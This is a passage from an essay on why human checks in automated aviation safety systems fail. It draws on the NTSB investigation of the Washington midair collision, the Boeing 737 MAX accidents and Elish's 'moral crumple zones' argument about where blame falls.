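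The board attributed his choice partly to workload. He was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although the tower had enough staff to split the job, and about 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft. Asking whether the pilot could see the jet took less thought than composing a warning. The question also fitted his expectations, since helicopter pilots at this airport routinely agreed to keep themselves clear of other traffic and had nearly always done so.

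Three separate algorithms can trigger the alert, but it looks and sounds the same however serious the conflict is, which didn't help the controller. During the previous half hour, alert tones were audible in 18 of his transmissions. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) listed desensitisation as a concern, but the controller's quick response does little to suggest he had stopped listening to alerts. The FAA's 2007 study counted any relevant message to a pilot as a response, so it would have counted his question. The share of alerts that controllers respond to can therefore be much higher than the share of conflicts they resolve.

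The people around him didn't provide a second check either. His assistant was writing down helicopter movements when she heard the alert. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break and didn't remember hearing it. On the jet, TCAS announced the traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it doesn't issue them near the ground.

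The NTSB put the FAA's route design first in its statement of probable cause. Even a helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude could pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway. Safety therefore depended on pilots seeing each other at night, and on a busy controller noticing when they hadn't.

### Replacing or improving the check

The NTSB (2026) asked the FAA for "more salient and meaningful alerts" that reflect the severity of the conflict, followed by training for controllers. An FAA manager had testified that available software changes could add colours or different sounds. Allendoerfer and colleagues had proposed graded warnings in 2007, 18 years before the collision. The NTSB objected that the task force in the House's safety bill wouldn't carry out its recommendation, because the bill required only a plan for improving the alert.

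The FAA's replies to the board became public on 18 May 2026. The Air Current reported that the agency had fully addressed seven recommendations and expected to address more than half by the end of 2027, but was only evaluating others. The FAA had also suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace. This reduces the need for the human check that failed, while a better alert would still give the controller the same few seconds to respond.

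Cockpit technology could provide another safeguard. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, a version of ACAS X that gave instructions at lower altitudes reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. On 7 December 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on a final text of the ROTOR Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), it would require aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

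### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the failure may have had little control over what the system did, but attention falls on that person's mistake, and the system and its makers escape some of the criticism. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

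The MAX fits her description closely, since Boeing relied on pilots to correct a system it hadn't told them about. But official investigators didn't blame only the crews. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators criticised the design as well as the pilots. A former head of accident investigation at the FAA told the paper that their report confirmed an unsafe design and inadequate FAA oversight. After the Washington collision, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described human error as the last event in a chain of systemic failures, according to AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable*.

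In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers over the Überlingen collision. By then, a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash had killed the controller. Even a careful investigation that assigns responsibility fairly can come too late to protect the person the public blames first.

One reply to Elish is that clear human responsibility makes operations safer. If nobody is specifically responsible for keeping two aircraft apart, each person may assume that someone else is watching, as the controller and the helicopter crew near Washington each partly did. A controller who is personally responsible has a reason to question a tool's advice and the authority to overrule it. A follow-up experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) to their study of automation bias supports this view. Students made fewer errors with an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable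 for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The reply is convincing only if the person can detect and correct the error. A controller who is held accountable may look at the radar display more often, but still can't see a TCAS instruction that the display doesn't show. Fear of blame may also discourage people from reporting near misses or suppressing useless alerts. EASA's view that users remain accountable at Levels 1 and 2 is reasonable when they have the time and information to judge the tool. When they don't, it makes sense to hold the manufacturer or provider responsible for claiming that users could judge it.

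### What accident reports can prove

A single accident can disprove an assumption that allows no exceptions. Boeing assumed that trained pilots would act immediately and follow the memorised procedure, so a single crew's failure to do so disproved the assumption. An assumption that pilots succeed 99% of the time is harder to disprove because it allows for occasional failures. Investigators can also identify conditions that an assessment left out, such as several alarms at once, a night of maintenance or one person doing two jobs.

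Accident reports rarely show how often human checks succeed. If crews safely handle 198 of 200 occurrences of a fault, their catch rate is 99%, and if they handle two of four, it is 50%. Investigators would have two crashes to study in either case. The MAX is unusual because the recorder on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed also held data from an earlier flight, whose crew had handled the fault safely.

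The NTSB reviewed FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 and found 348 encounters near Washington in which a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of an airplane. One ended in a collision. The count doesn't show how often a controller or pilot intervened in the others, or how often the aircraft missed each other by luck. The board wrote that controllers perform "very effectively and reliably" the vast majority of the time, which is plausible but too vague to use as a catch rate.

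Investigators also know how the flight ended, which can make a warning seem more obvious than it was. To the controller, the alert 26 seconds before the Washington collision looked and sounded the same as the others he had heard that evening.
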